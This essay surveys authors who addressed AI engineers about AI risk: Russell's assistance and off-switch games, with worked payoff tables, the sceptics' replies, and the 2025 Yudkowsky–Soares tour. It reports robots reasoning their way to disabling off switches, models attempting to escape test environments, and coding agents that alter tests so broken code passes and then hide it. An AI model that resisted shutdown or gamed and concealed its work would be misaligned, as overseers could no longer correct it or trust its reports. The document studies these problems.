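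James Manyika, chairman of the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, interviewed Russell for the institute's *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society*. It is an edited conversation, without an audience of employees.

Russell also reached AI developers through their own conferences and media. Carnegie Council (2020) interviewed him shortly after he spoke at the AAAI conference, a large meeting of AI researchers, and he appeared on Changelog, a podcast for software developers. *Stuart Russell's Recent Media Appearances* (2020), a list from CHAI, his research centre at Berkeley, includes the Turing Lecture in May 2020, which drew more than 700 people, and the keynote at the European Conference on AI that August, but no company talk. After the Turing Lecture, he answered many of the audience's questions in writing. The list covers only a few months,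 when the pandemic had stopped most visits to offices, so it is weak evidence of whether he spoke at companies in the autumn of 2019.

No company recording has turned up for two other authors of the period either. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* is about whether machine learning systems do what their designers intend. According to the abstract for his 2021 University of Vermont lecture, also titled *The Alignment Problem*, the subject had moved within five years from the margins of the field to arguably its central concern. Toby Ord discussed *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's future, in a Future of Life Institute podcast released on 1 April 2020, during the first lockdowns.

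Russell changed his argument very little from one lecture to another, so his other lectures are probably a good guide to what he would have told a company. Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of slides from before the book, already used King Midas, a robot fetching coffee and an estimate of the value of human-level AI. He gave both Manyika and a university audience in Vienna the example of how cheap travel to Australia had become. The abstract for a later talk, in UC Santa Barbara's *2021 Responsible Machine Learning Summit* (2021), also moves from the benefits of AI to whether people should worry about machines that make better decisions than they do.

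### The standard model

In his slides for a talk in Vienna, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*, Russell wrote that getting to Australia in 1800 would have cost $1 billion, taken ten years and probably killed the traveler. By 2020, the trip cost $1,000 and took a day. He thought human-level AI could bring similar savings to building houses, teaching children and training surgeons.

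Russell estimated that if AI gave everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living, world output would rise about tenfold, a gain worth $13,500 trillion today. This assumes that output rises from $75 trillion to $750 trillion a year and stays there. Discounted at 5% a year, a permanent gain of $675 trillion a year is worth $675 trillion ÷ 0.05 = $13,500 trillion.

Because there was so much to gain from AI, Russell wanted a better reason for worry than that smarter things are dangerous. He told Manyika that people have to understand why they would lose control, and he traced the cause to the definition of AI. People count as intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. Researchers applied this idea to machines, but machines have no objectives of their own, so engineers have to supply the objectives. Russell calls this approach, in which machines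 optimise a fixed objective supplied by people, the *standard model*.

The standard model works well for people only if the objective is complete and correct. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food, drink and family all did. Russell says that in stories about genies, the third wish is always to undo the first two.

Russell's main modern example was social media. An algorithm designed to get as many clicks as possible can learn what each user likes, but it can also change the user. Someone with strong political opinions clicks more predictably than someone with mixed ones, so showing videos that make people's views more extreme can bring in more clicks. In an interview released in mid-2020, Russell told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that he had never seen Facebook's or Google's code and that his account was hypothetical. Soon afterwards,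 he was describing the effect as fact. The example clearly explains how a simple objective could do damage, but it is weak evidence that this happened.

Russell also gave a clearer example from laboratory research, which he recalled as the work of Karl Sims. Sims wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could run, and scored them on the highest speed their centre of mass reached. The winners were enormously tall trees that reached high speeds by falling over.

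Russell argued that these failures get worse as AI improves, because a more capable system finds more ways to raise its score and is harder to stop. This argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. He accepted that one was possible in principle but pointed out that diminishing returns might prevent it, and he didn't want readers to think they were safe without one.

### The assistance game

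Russell's alternative has three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
2. The machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the machine's main source of information about them.

An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of this arrangement. A person and a machine both act, and both get the same payoff, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the machine has to learn it from the person's behaviour.

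A system can learn what people want much as people interpret each other. Someone who sees a man take cash from a machine assumes that he wants money. If the man steps back and does it again in front of a camera, the better explanation is that he is acting in a film. A system can start with a range of possible goals, give each a probability, and revise the probabilities as it watches.

A machine that is unsure of its owner's preferences can also ask about them. Russell gave Manyika the example of an assistant in an expensive Paris hotel that knows its owner wants coffee but not how much the owner would pay. The only coffee it can find costs €13, so it asks whether the owner would rather wait ten minutes for coffee from a cheaper café.

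The off switch is the most important case. In the Vienna slides, a robot under the standard model disables its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, the same reason the milk-fetching robot in Soares's lecture took the safer path. It also decides to Taser all the other customers at Starbucks. A robot that is uncertain about its objective reasons that a person would switch it off only if it were doing something wrong. It doesn't want to do anything wrong, so it leaves the switch alone.

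Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper Russell co-wrote, turned this reasoning into mathematics. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −20. The person knows which is true, but the robot knows only the odds. Its expected payoffs are:

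- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to the person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by deferring, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives in this game, and is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

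The result depends on the robot treating the switch as information about what the action is worth. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of the action's worth, waiting would give 0.5 × (−2) = −1, which is worse than switching itself off. Russell's robot has a reason to keep its switch working, because without it the robot loses the benefit of the person's knowledge. Soares's broom had no reason to keep its suspend button working once the designers had corrected its score.

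### When deferring stops paying

The calculation assumes that the person knows what the action is worth and always chooses correctly, that asking costs nothing, and that the robot is really uncertain. Changing the numbers shows how much these assumptions matter. The last column of this table assumes a person who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time:

| Chance the action is worth +10 | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time |
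|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is 90% sure still does better by asking this person, but one that is 99% sure does better by disabling the switch. Even with a perfect judge, the 99% sure robot would gain only 0.2 by asking, so it would also do better by acting alone if the time or trouble of asking outweighed that gain.

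Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic kind of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but reached the same conclusion. They gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be irresponsible if it offered the child a big red off switch. But an overconfident robot might treat every adult like a toddler. Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people are imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

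Real people also lack information that a machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, with Russell again among the co-authors, studied an assistant that helps someone delete files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant has code that works on only one of them. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

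| User's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Only the user knows the version, and only the assistant knows which code it has. If the assistant always asks, a user on 1.0 refuses, because running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and a user on 2.0 agrees, because it is worth 2. The average over all cases is 1. If the assistant instead runs the code for 1.0 without asking, and asks only about the code for 2.0, the average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. This is the best plan for both of them, even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant acts without asking half the time.

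The assistant could solve this problem by telling the user which code it has. The user would then run the code only when it worked, for an average of (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues proved that when one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. In some cases, however, a partial remedy, such as giving the person more information or allowing a little communication, makes the machine defer less often.

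Another gap is that the robot in the original game gets information only from the person at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself. This matters for Russell's wider proposal because he expected machines to learn about human preferences from everything people have written.

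People's mistakes also make it hard to infer what they want from what they do. Someone who loses a chess game may have wanted to win and played badly, or may have been letting a child win. The notes to a Future of Life Institute interview with Russell about the book cite a paper whose title says that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, is not enough to settle such questions. In his slides, Russell refers the problem to psychology and neuroscience.

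Russell told 80,000 Hours that his three principles don't guarantee safety. The usual mathematics treats the machine's program as separate from the world it acts on, but a real machine could persuade someone to rewire it or swap its chips. He compared this to a spy getting around an unbreakable code by bouncing a laser off the typist's window. One of his Vienna slides includes the line "Theorem: Robot is provably beneficial", which is true only within the model.

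The principles also do not settle whom the machine should serve. A machine that served only its owner would neglect everyone else, and could find loopholes in laws against antisocial behaviour. A machine that weighed everyone's interests equally might leave its owner to help people in greater need in Somalia, so few customers would buy it. Russell's slides list misuse and overuse of AI as "completely unsolved". Overuse here means that people come to depend on machines until they lose their own abilities.

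### Safety as ordinary engineering

Russell had just sent the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* to the publisher when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. He said that its opening chapters now explain to students that the standard model is wrong and describe his alternative, but then have to explain that the field's technical methods all assume the standard model. For example, search algorithms need a known goal, and reinforcement learning needs a known reward.

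The new edition could reach many more future developers than a lunchtime talk, and it came from inside the field. Russell thought his position made it easier for him to change the standard model than for MIRI, whose researchers "come from a different background".

He also presented safety as part of the engineer's job rather than an added moral duty. His closing slide in Vienna read, "It's not AI Ethics, it's AI". In his view, a machine that is supposed to benefit people is a bad machine if it pursues the wrong objective. He expected companies to have commercial reasons to agree, because customers would pay more for an assistant that understood their preferences well enough to schedule meetings unaided.

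His other commercial argument was that a single domestic robot cooking the family cat for dinner could ruin the market for every manufacturer, much as he thought Chernobyl had wrecked the nuclear industry. He overstated Chernobyl's effect, since construction of nuclear plants had already slowed before the accident in 1986. He had a closer parallel in self-driving cars, where fatal crashes by some companies caused problems for the others.

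Russell wanted AI to have rules similar to those for bridges, which only qualified engineers may design. He proposed testing recommendation algorithms on small groups before release, to see whether people became more extreme or more accepting of violence. He borrowed a line from Tegmark to say that something ought to stand between "a bunch of dudes chugging red bull" and billions of users. But he opposed a ban on AI research, and he thought it was too early to require his three principles by law, because nobody yet knew how to build systems that followed them.

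### Russell's answers to AI researchers

Russell used to list AI researchers' objections in his talks, along with his replies. He stopped when the list reached about 28 objections because it took up too much time. No questions from a company audience survive, so his accounts of what researchers said are the closest substitute. These accounts are one-sided, and he had chosen objections he thought he could answer.

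One argument was that superintelligent AI is impossible, or centuries away. Russell found this odd coming from people whose field aims to create it, and compared them to a leading cancer researcher announcing that nobody will ever cure cancer. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, suggested that researchers might expect useful but limited tools. Russell replied that a program able to understand one textbook could read all the others "before lunch". He expected human-level AI later than most AI researchers did, and was puzzled that people called him the alarmist.

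Others told him that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over. Russell answered that a calculator's ability is extremely narrow, while AI was becoming superhuman over broader areas. When some said people could just switch off a dangerous system, he answered with the coffee argument and added that companies keep harmful algorithms running because those algorithms make money.

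Russell also described an exchange in Facebook comments with Yann LeCun, who led the company's AI research. By Russell's account, LeCun said nobody would be stupid enough to give a powerful machine the wrong objective. Russell asked about clicks, and LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped using them and conceded that they had been the wrong objective. That concession is a good answer to the claim that nobody would make the mistake, but Facebook had also noticed the problem and changed the objective, roughly as optimists expect engineers to do. Russell responded that the company had adjusted its measures without removing the harm.

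Wiblin pressed Russell harder on the orthogonality thesis. Russell said the thesis describes every existing AI system, since he could train the same program to win at chess or to lose. Wiblin accepted this but asked whether engineers might get better at giving AI the right goals as they made it more capable, as they had made aircraft both larger and safer. Russell pointed to Chernobyl, where people knew the technology was dangerous and still failed to prevent a disaster. This example shows that progress on safety isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that progress is unlikely. Russell expected the field to change course eventually.

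Russell thought much of the resistance was defensive, because people naturally object when told their work could help end the world. Some researchers may be defensive, but that doesn't show their objections are wrong.

Russell predicted that within a few years everyone would claim never to have believed in fixed objectives. Developers have since trained chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. This avoids having to write down everything people want, which Russell argued nobody can do. But developers commonly turn the ratings into a score and train the chatbot to score highly, which is still the standard model, with a learned objective. Garber and colleagues cite an argument that assistance games would work better, because a single system would both learn what people want and decide how to act, and could ask questions when unsure.

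## Authors who told engineers that the risk was overstated or lay elsewhere

Google also hosted authors who thought fear of an AI catastrophe was mistaken or a distraction. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, spoke there in November 2015, fourteen months after Bostrom, and the data scientist Cathy O'Neil spoke in 2016. Captions survive for all of Domingos's talk, including the employees' questions, but the only written record of O'Neil's is a short description of the video.

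No company talk has been found for two sceptical books from 2019, Gary Marcus's *Rebooting AI* and Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence*. Kate Crawford, who wrote *Atlas of AI*, was a Microsoft employee.

### Domingos and the master algorithm

iGotOffer's *Pedro Domingos* (2015) gives 27 November as the date Google uploaded the video. One employee asked about TensorFlow, the machine learning software that Google had released on 9 November, so Domingos must have spoken between those dates.

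Domingos told his audience that machine learning has five schools, which respectively work backwards from facts to rules, imitate the brain, simulate evolution, update probabilities, and reason by analogy. Each solves a problem that the others can't, and his book, *The Master Algorithm*, is about combining them into one program that could learn anything from data. He thought major ideas were still missing and asked his listeners to look for them.

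Domingos raised the catastrophe argument only as a joke. He described robots that evolve in the physical world, with the fittest of each generation programming the 3-D printer that makes the next. "If 'Terminator' comes to pass, this might be how we get there," he said, adding that the robots were not yet ready to take over the world.

Domingos did, however, describe the design that worries the risk authors. His learner needs a function that scores each candidate program, and he said the user should supply it, such as profit for a company or some measure of happiness for a consumer. The learner should be able to optimise "anybody's objective function". Domingos presented this as an advantage, but Stuart Russell later named it the standard model and blamed it for the danger.

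In the last chapter of the book, Domingos rejects the idea that computers will develop goals of their own and exterminate people. His strongest point is that people stay in charge however good the learner gets at searching, because it only looks for better ways to pass a test they have set. This counters the fear of rebellion, but it doesn't help someone who has chosen a bad test, since the broom in Nate Soares's example floods the workshop without ever developing a goal of its own.

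Google staff asked him six questions. Three were about technical details, such as whether his methods suited natural language and how to stop evolving programs from growing without limit. One was about TensorFlow. The other two were about his proposal for a single recommender system that would model a person as well as a best friend knows them, and recommend jobs, houses and what to study.

One employee asked what would keep such a system from being self-fulfilling or steering a person down a particular path. Domingos answered that it would keep learning. If it did the wrong thing, the user would show unhappiness in some way and it would try something else. This works when the user dislikes a film, but not if the system has changed what the user likes, as Russell later argued about social media, because the user then has no reason to complain.

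The other employee asked about privacy. Domingos said that anyone else who held such a model of him would have too much power, and he proposed companies that would look after people's data the way banks look after money. Nobody asked whether a program that could learn anything might be dangerous.

### The dismissals of 2015

Domingos had been more direct that spring. UW CSE's *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a post by his university department, summarises a student newspaper article in which he and his colleague Dan Weld said that people greatly exaggerated the danger of a machine takeover. They said machines lacked common sense and were limited by their programming and the goals people gave them. Domingos said the real problem was that computers are "too stupid and they've already taken over the world".

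Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google Brain and was by then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that a better comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Ng was describing a distant accident, while Russell was describing the goal of AI research, which was to build machines as capable as people.

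The two Washington professors conceded that computers might misinterpret people's instructions and that AI with general intelligence would need safeguards, although they thought such AI was a long way off. They therefore disagreed with Bostrom mainly about when work on safeguards had to start.

Domingos was still unworried after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. According to an article about an interview with him, also titled *Pedro Domingos*, he thought human-level AI within ten years was conceivable but about as likely as being struck by lightning. He wanted some people, but not most, to think about the risk to humanity, and he suspected their work would prove useless because the eventual systems would be so different.

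### Harm from systems that are not intelligent

O'Neil thought mathematical models were already doing damage. The blurb for her Google talk, preserved in a listing of O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, describes the talk as an alarm about models that "threaten to rip apart our social fabric". A photograph in the encyclopaedia entry *Cathy O'Neil* shows her at Google's office in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2016. The closest comparison is a lecture she gave at Harvard on 4 October that year. The Shorenstein Center's *Cathy O’Neil—Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) reports her concern that algorithms influenced hiring and criminal sentencing while people had little way of knowing how they worked.

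The book opens with Sarah Wysocki, a teacher in Washington, D.C., whom parents and her principal praised. The school district fired her because of a score that a model calculated from her pupils' test results. She suspected that another school had inflated the pupils' earlier results, which would have made them seem to get worse in her class. But nobody could explain the score to her well enough for her to challenge it.

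Domingos's answer about recommender systems doesn't fit this case well. He relied on unhappy users to correct the machine, but a teacher who loses her job doesn't appear in the model's data as a mistake. The district sees only that it has removed a teacher with a low score. O'Neil concludes that engineers have to look for such errors deliberately, and her book supports audits of algorithms and an ethical oath for the people who build them.

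Her argument does not depend on a forecast about AI, because even a crude formula can ruin someone's career if an institution trusts it and the person can't appeal. It is compatible with the catastrophe argument, and Russell used recommendation algorithms as evidence for his version of that argument. But work on the two problems competes for money and attention. Max Tegmark replied that fixing today's faults trains people for the harder problem. That is plausible for reliability, but a perfectly reliable score would not have given Wysocki a right of appeal.

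Kate Crawford looks at the harm of making AI as well as using it. In Metter (2021), *Q&A with Microsoft Research's Kate Crawford on Her New Book*, an interview published by Microsoft, she says that AI is a set of material systems, though people usually present it as abstract and immaterial. She wrote *Atlas of AI* to map how people make AI and to understand its "wider planetary costs". The interviewer was a colleague, so the interview doesn't show how Microsoft's engineers would have questioned her.

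### Cegłowski on the idea that eats smart people

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked the catastrophe argument at a conference for web developers in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. *Superintelligence* (2016) is his own text of the lecture and does not include audience questions. He first considers the argument on its merits, then looks at the people who believe it.

Cegłowski gives the example of visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO is coming. You might be unable to refute them after an hour's conversation, but everything in your experience says that they belong to a cult. He thinks AI risk deserves similar suspicion because it offers its believers a godlike being, immortality and an approaching apocalypse, and makes a few clever programmers responsible for trillions of future lives. Its believers, who prize intelligence, also hear that intelligence is the most powerful thing in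 the universe. He calls the subject "string theory for programmers", enjoyable to reason about and impossible to test.

This is a good reason for programmers to check their enthusiasm, but it doesn't show whether the argument is true. In Cegłowski's own opening example, physicists in 1945 asked whether an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. The question must have sounded absurd to outsiders, but he calls it a legitimate concern, and the physicists settled it with a calculation. He says they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions well. Nobody has a comparable theory of machine intelligence, so confident reassurance and confident alarm are equally hard to justify.

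Playing down the risk can also flatter engineers. Domingos offered Google's engineers a share in an algorithm that would cure cancer, a grander role than most of the risk authors gave them. When Douglas Hofstadter told some of the company's AI specialists that he was terrified, they seemed mystified or embarrassed rather than tempted.

Several of Cegłowski's inside arguments question whether intelligence brings power. He says that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns lost to emus in the 1930s. Bostrom would point to gorillas, whose survival depends on people even though no one could persuade a gorilla by argument. The emus also did worse later, when the authorities paid hunters a bounty for each bird. But Cegłowski is right that an AI on a server would at first have to act through people, and how easily it could persuade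 them is a separate question from how intelligent it is.

He also doubts that a very intelligent system would have a single simple goal, or any ambition. The cleverest person he ever met was a roommate who spent his time smoking cannabis and playing a computer game. The roommate is better evidence against the assumption that every intelligent system will seek power than against the orthogonality thesis, which allows for a lazy genius. A risk author could reply that companies will choose, train and sell systems that finish tasks, and that instrumental convergence is about such systems.

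One of Cegłowski's objections supports the view he is arguing against. He says people can't even build a secure webcam, so they have no hope of writing a flawless moral code for a machine that rewrites itself. Soares also used the difficulty of computer security, but to argue that AI was dangerous.

Cegłowski wanted developers to deal with surveillance and the ways people use machine learning to exploit each other. He feared that the industry's leaders were too distracted by superintelligence to work on these problems, and quoted a warning about everyone who "contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains".

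### Goertzel's disagreement with Bostrom

Ben Goertzel, who in 2007 had urged Google's staff to work on general AI, also thought that the catastrophe argument appealed to its audience's vanity. In his 2015 paper, he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky attracted young enthusiasts who wanted to feel like "members of an exclusive club of super-brights". He thought Bostrom had taken nearly all his main ideas from Yudkowsky and rewritten them for a sober, grown-up readership. He saw elitism in both men, and objected to their suggestion that it might be best for a small group to develop advanced AI in secret.

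But Cegłowski would have counted Goertzel among the believers in superintelligence. Goertzel expected human-level AI within one or two decades, sooner than most of the experts in Bostrom's surveys. He agreed with Bostrom that superintelligence would probably follow within years, and thought Ray Kurzweil's estimate of sixteen years between human-level AI and the Singularity was too long. He also agreed with Bostrom about how far such a mind could surpass Einstein's.

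Goertzel and Bostrom disagree about how likely superintelligence is to lead to disaster. Goertzel thought Bostrom had shown only that disaster was possible, not that it was likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by some date. If it would then have a 90% chance of causing catastrophe, the overall risk is 45%. If that chance is 2%, the overall risk is 1%. Bostrom could reply that even 1% is far too high when everyone's life is at stake. That is a strong argument for research, but a much weaker one for secrecy or for the heavy regulation that Goertzel took him to be recommending.

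Goertzel preferred the idea of "open-ended intelligence" to the reward-maximising AI that worried Bostrom. In this idea, which comes from a paper by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, a mind organises itself and outgrows its earlier aims as it interacts with a changing world. Such a mind would be unlikely to make paperclips forever, but it might also outgrow any concern for people, as Tegmark's children outgrew their Lego. Russell's assistance game also avoids giving the machine a fixed objective, but it gives the machine a reason to keep paying attention to people.

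### Objections that depended on the AI of the time

Some of the sceptics' claims described the systems they knew. In the abstract for a Caltech lecture, Marcus (2019), in *Rebooting AI*, wrote that "even the ability to read at grade-school level eludes current approaches". He thought that deep learning was valuable but "radically incomplete" as a route to general intelligence. Progress has overtaken several objections of this kind:

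| Objection | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Computers are too stupid to be a threat (Domingos, 2015) | AI has proved famous open problems in mathematics, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more |
| A trained network contains nothing it could adjust to improve itself (Cegłowski, 2016) | AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so it can help to build its successors |
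| People would have to raise an AI for decades (Cegłowski, 2016) | Developers train models in months, largely on stored text, and can copy them |
| Nobody can test the argument by experiment (Cegłowski, 2016) | Researchers test models for deception and resistance to shutdown |
| AI can't read at grade-school level (Marcus, 2019) | Models read and analyse long professional documents |

Goertzel complained about reward and found open-ended minds less alarming. But developers still rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn reward, so the industry has not built the open-ended minds he described.

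Improvements in AI don't settle the objections about motives, or show that the outcome Bostrom considers possible is probable. Some sceptics also still doubt how much the systems can do. Mitchell's CV lists a 2019 newspaper essay against fear of "superintelligent A.I." and a 2026 paper titled "Illusions of abstraction in contemporary AI".

O'Neil returned to the subject in SuperDataScience's *Weapons of Math Destruction, Ten Years On, with Dr. Cathy O'Neil*. Her interviewer described AI that could match an expert at any remote job, from law to software. She called this "so beyond what I think is reasonable or plausible", and asked whether anyone would choose a restaurant because of a glowing review written by AI. Her example suits work that depends on having been somewhere or on being answerable for a judgement, but it is less convincing for software, where agents already do much of the work.

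### Why Google hosted both sides

Publishers' schedules help explain why these authors spoke when they did. Domingos also spoke about his book at Microsoft Research, according to his abstract for *The Master Algorithm*, and at Google the host told the audience that copies were on sale outside. The host introduced him as being "at the very forefront of the search for the master algorithm", probably reading from publicity material. Almost the same words appear in the video's description, which GMHowe (2015), in *Pedro Domingos*, copied to LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI risk. O'Neil's visit was in the year her book came out, which is consistent with a book tour.

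The hosts' interests are easier to see at Microsoft. WGBH Forum Network's *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2017) lists a reading by O'Neil on 11 July 2017, about ten months after her book came out, when the first tour would have been over. Her hosts were a Harvard research centre and Microsoft Research's Social Media Collective, which studies technology and society, so they had an obvious professional reason to invite her. No such explanation survives from the volunteers who invited Domingos or O'Neil to Google.

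Openness is harder to demonstrate, although Google did let its staff hear critics of its industry and put the recordings online. There is no sign that anyone chose Domingos as an answer to Bostrom, and Domingos hardly mentioned AI risk. A series with so many talks would probably host both sides of many disputes without anyone planning it.

Companies can also easily tolerate criticism from an outside author, because the visit ends after an hour. Google had more trouble with Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its research on AI ethics. She left in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take her name off it. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

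## Book tours on AI risk after ChatGPT

Google continued to host authors who wrote about AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. For January 2023 through December 2026, however, there is no known record of a visiting author warning staff at Google or any other AI company about an AI catastrophe. Companies don't publish every talk, so such talks may have taken place, and there is no evidence that a company turned an author away.

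The evidence on company talks consists of podcast listings, a video index and event notices. For the main book of the period, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, there are also interview transcripts and a student newspaper's report of a lecture.

### AI authors at Google

The closest thing to a warning was *Verity Harding* (2024), a 32-minute Talks at Google event from April 2024. Harding had been head of policy at DeepMind, and her book *AI Needs You* argues that the future of AI "cannot be left only to those building it". But Google's description presents the talk as hopeful and focuses on who should govern AI, without mentioning superintelligence.

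Other authors who spoke about AI at Google were more optimistic. In March 2025 Talks at Google (2025) released a podcast of Daniela Rus and Gregory Mone discussing *The Heart and the Chip*, whose subtitle includes the phrase "bright future with robots". It also released episodes that year on how AI can improve well-being and how people and AI can "co-create" value.

None of the roughly fifty podcast episodes that Google released between late February 2025 and mid-April 2026 features an AI risk author. This is limited evidence about whom Google was hosting, because the podcast includes only some of the videos and many episodes repeated talks from years earlier. Google also slowed from about two episodes a week to only four in total between 6 August 2025 and mid-April 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in September 2025, when the podcast was featuring hardly any authors.

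Google also discussed AI's dangers in a separate programme, Dialogues on Technology and Society. Google's *6 new conversations with global leaders on AI and society* describes the programme's aim as engaging with people who hold different views of AI. Google's *Introducing a new podcast series about technology and society* announced the related podcast, whose guests included Ngaire Woods, an Oxford professor of government. Her interviewer was James Manyika, who had questioned Stuart Russell for McKinsey and was by then a senior vice-president at Google. Google's own leaders held these conversations for the public, so they don't show what employees would have asked.

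### Four other books

Brief searches found no company talks for four other prominent books of the period, though all four authors had worked or spoken at Google.

Ray Kurzweil, a Google employee, had the warmest support from the industry. His book *The Singularity is Nearer* includes praise from Vint Cerf, Google's "chief internet evangelist", and Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI.

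Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, was running another AI company, Inflection, when he published his own warning about AI, *The Coming Wave*, in 2023. He discussed the book at a public Intelligence Squared event that September, and UCSB's *Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) advertised his October event in Santa Barbara as an urgent warning of "unprecedented risks" to global order. He also presented it at Stanford, where Stanford HAI recorded the session. Staff at Inflection and Microsoft didn't need a visiting author to warn them about AI, since their own leader had written a book about its dangers. But he wanted to contain the technology while building it, and companies can accept that message much more easily than a demand to stop.

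The historian Yuval Noah Harari discussed an earlier book at a Talks at Google event in 2018. In *Nexus* (2024), he describes AI systems as agents that make decisions and produce ideas themselves, unlike printing presses or radios.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and govern it well, then asks what anyone would do all day once machines did all the useful work, as Skeptic explained. This is the opposite of the question he had taken to Google ten years earlier.

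### The tour for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. Its thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They add that they are not exaggerating for effect.

Before publication, MIRI, the authors' research institute, described the book in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public", and offered two online question sessions to people who ordered early. On publication day, MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) offered support to reading groups. Campaigners also organised events, and PauseAI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists readings that autumn in London, Berlin, San Francisco, Canberra and Phoenix.

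The book reached number seven on the New York Times bestseller list. According to MIRI (2026), a congressman held up a copy at a hearing in January 2026, and the authors joined other researchers to brief Senator Bernie Sanders.

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke with the physicist Greg Kestin at Harvard's Science Center, in an event Harvard (2026) listed as one of its science book talks. He had a lunchtime session at the law school the next day. Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026) advertised an "opportunity to push back" and said the organisers wanted to find the strongest counterarguments. The notice came out before the event, so it doesn't include the objections people raised.

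The tour did come close to the industry's offices when Soares took questions at a venue in San Francisco. Mox's undated page for the event, *Q&A with Nate Soares, co-author of 'If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies'*, shows 46 people attending. Some may have worked at AI companies, but the page doesn't give their jobs. Soares also planned to speak at a march in San Francisco on 21 March 2026. Its organisers wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to commit to pausing their most advanced research if every other major laboratory did the same.

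No talk at an AI company has turned up from this tour. This may be because MIRI was mainly trying to reach governments. Companies may also have been reluctant to host speakers who wanted their business closed, although Google had invited critics before. Nothing on record shows whether the authors asked for an invitation or received one.

### From a research problem to a demand to stop

About nine years after giving Google's programmers a problem to work on, Soares wanted governments to stop the work that had produced it.

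His description of AI had also changed. At Google he argued that an AI system is its source code. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that AI is "not traditional software". When a model tries to escape from a test environment, engineers can't find and switch off a line of code that makes it do so. They understand the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers, but not what those numbers do afterwards. He called such systems "grown rather than crafted", and compared training them to breeding animals without understanding their DNA.

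At Harvard, Nate Soares began with a mad scientist who breeds extremely intelligent "razor crabs" and plans to put them in charge of factories and weapons. He said people should worry before the crabs started winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and showed headlines about AI models that had already won them. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, reported the talk in *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026).

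Soares kept the comparison with evolution and birth control from his Google lecture, but he could now add examples from real products. He told the Harvard audience about coding agents that are asked to fix a program and instead change the tests so that the broken program passes. If the user complains, the agent apologises and sometimes changes the tests again, "but hide[s] that fact better". Many programmers will have seen this behaviour themselves, unlike the broom example in the Google lecture, which was a thought experiment.

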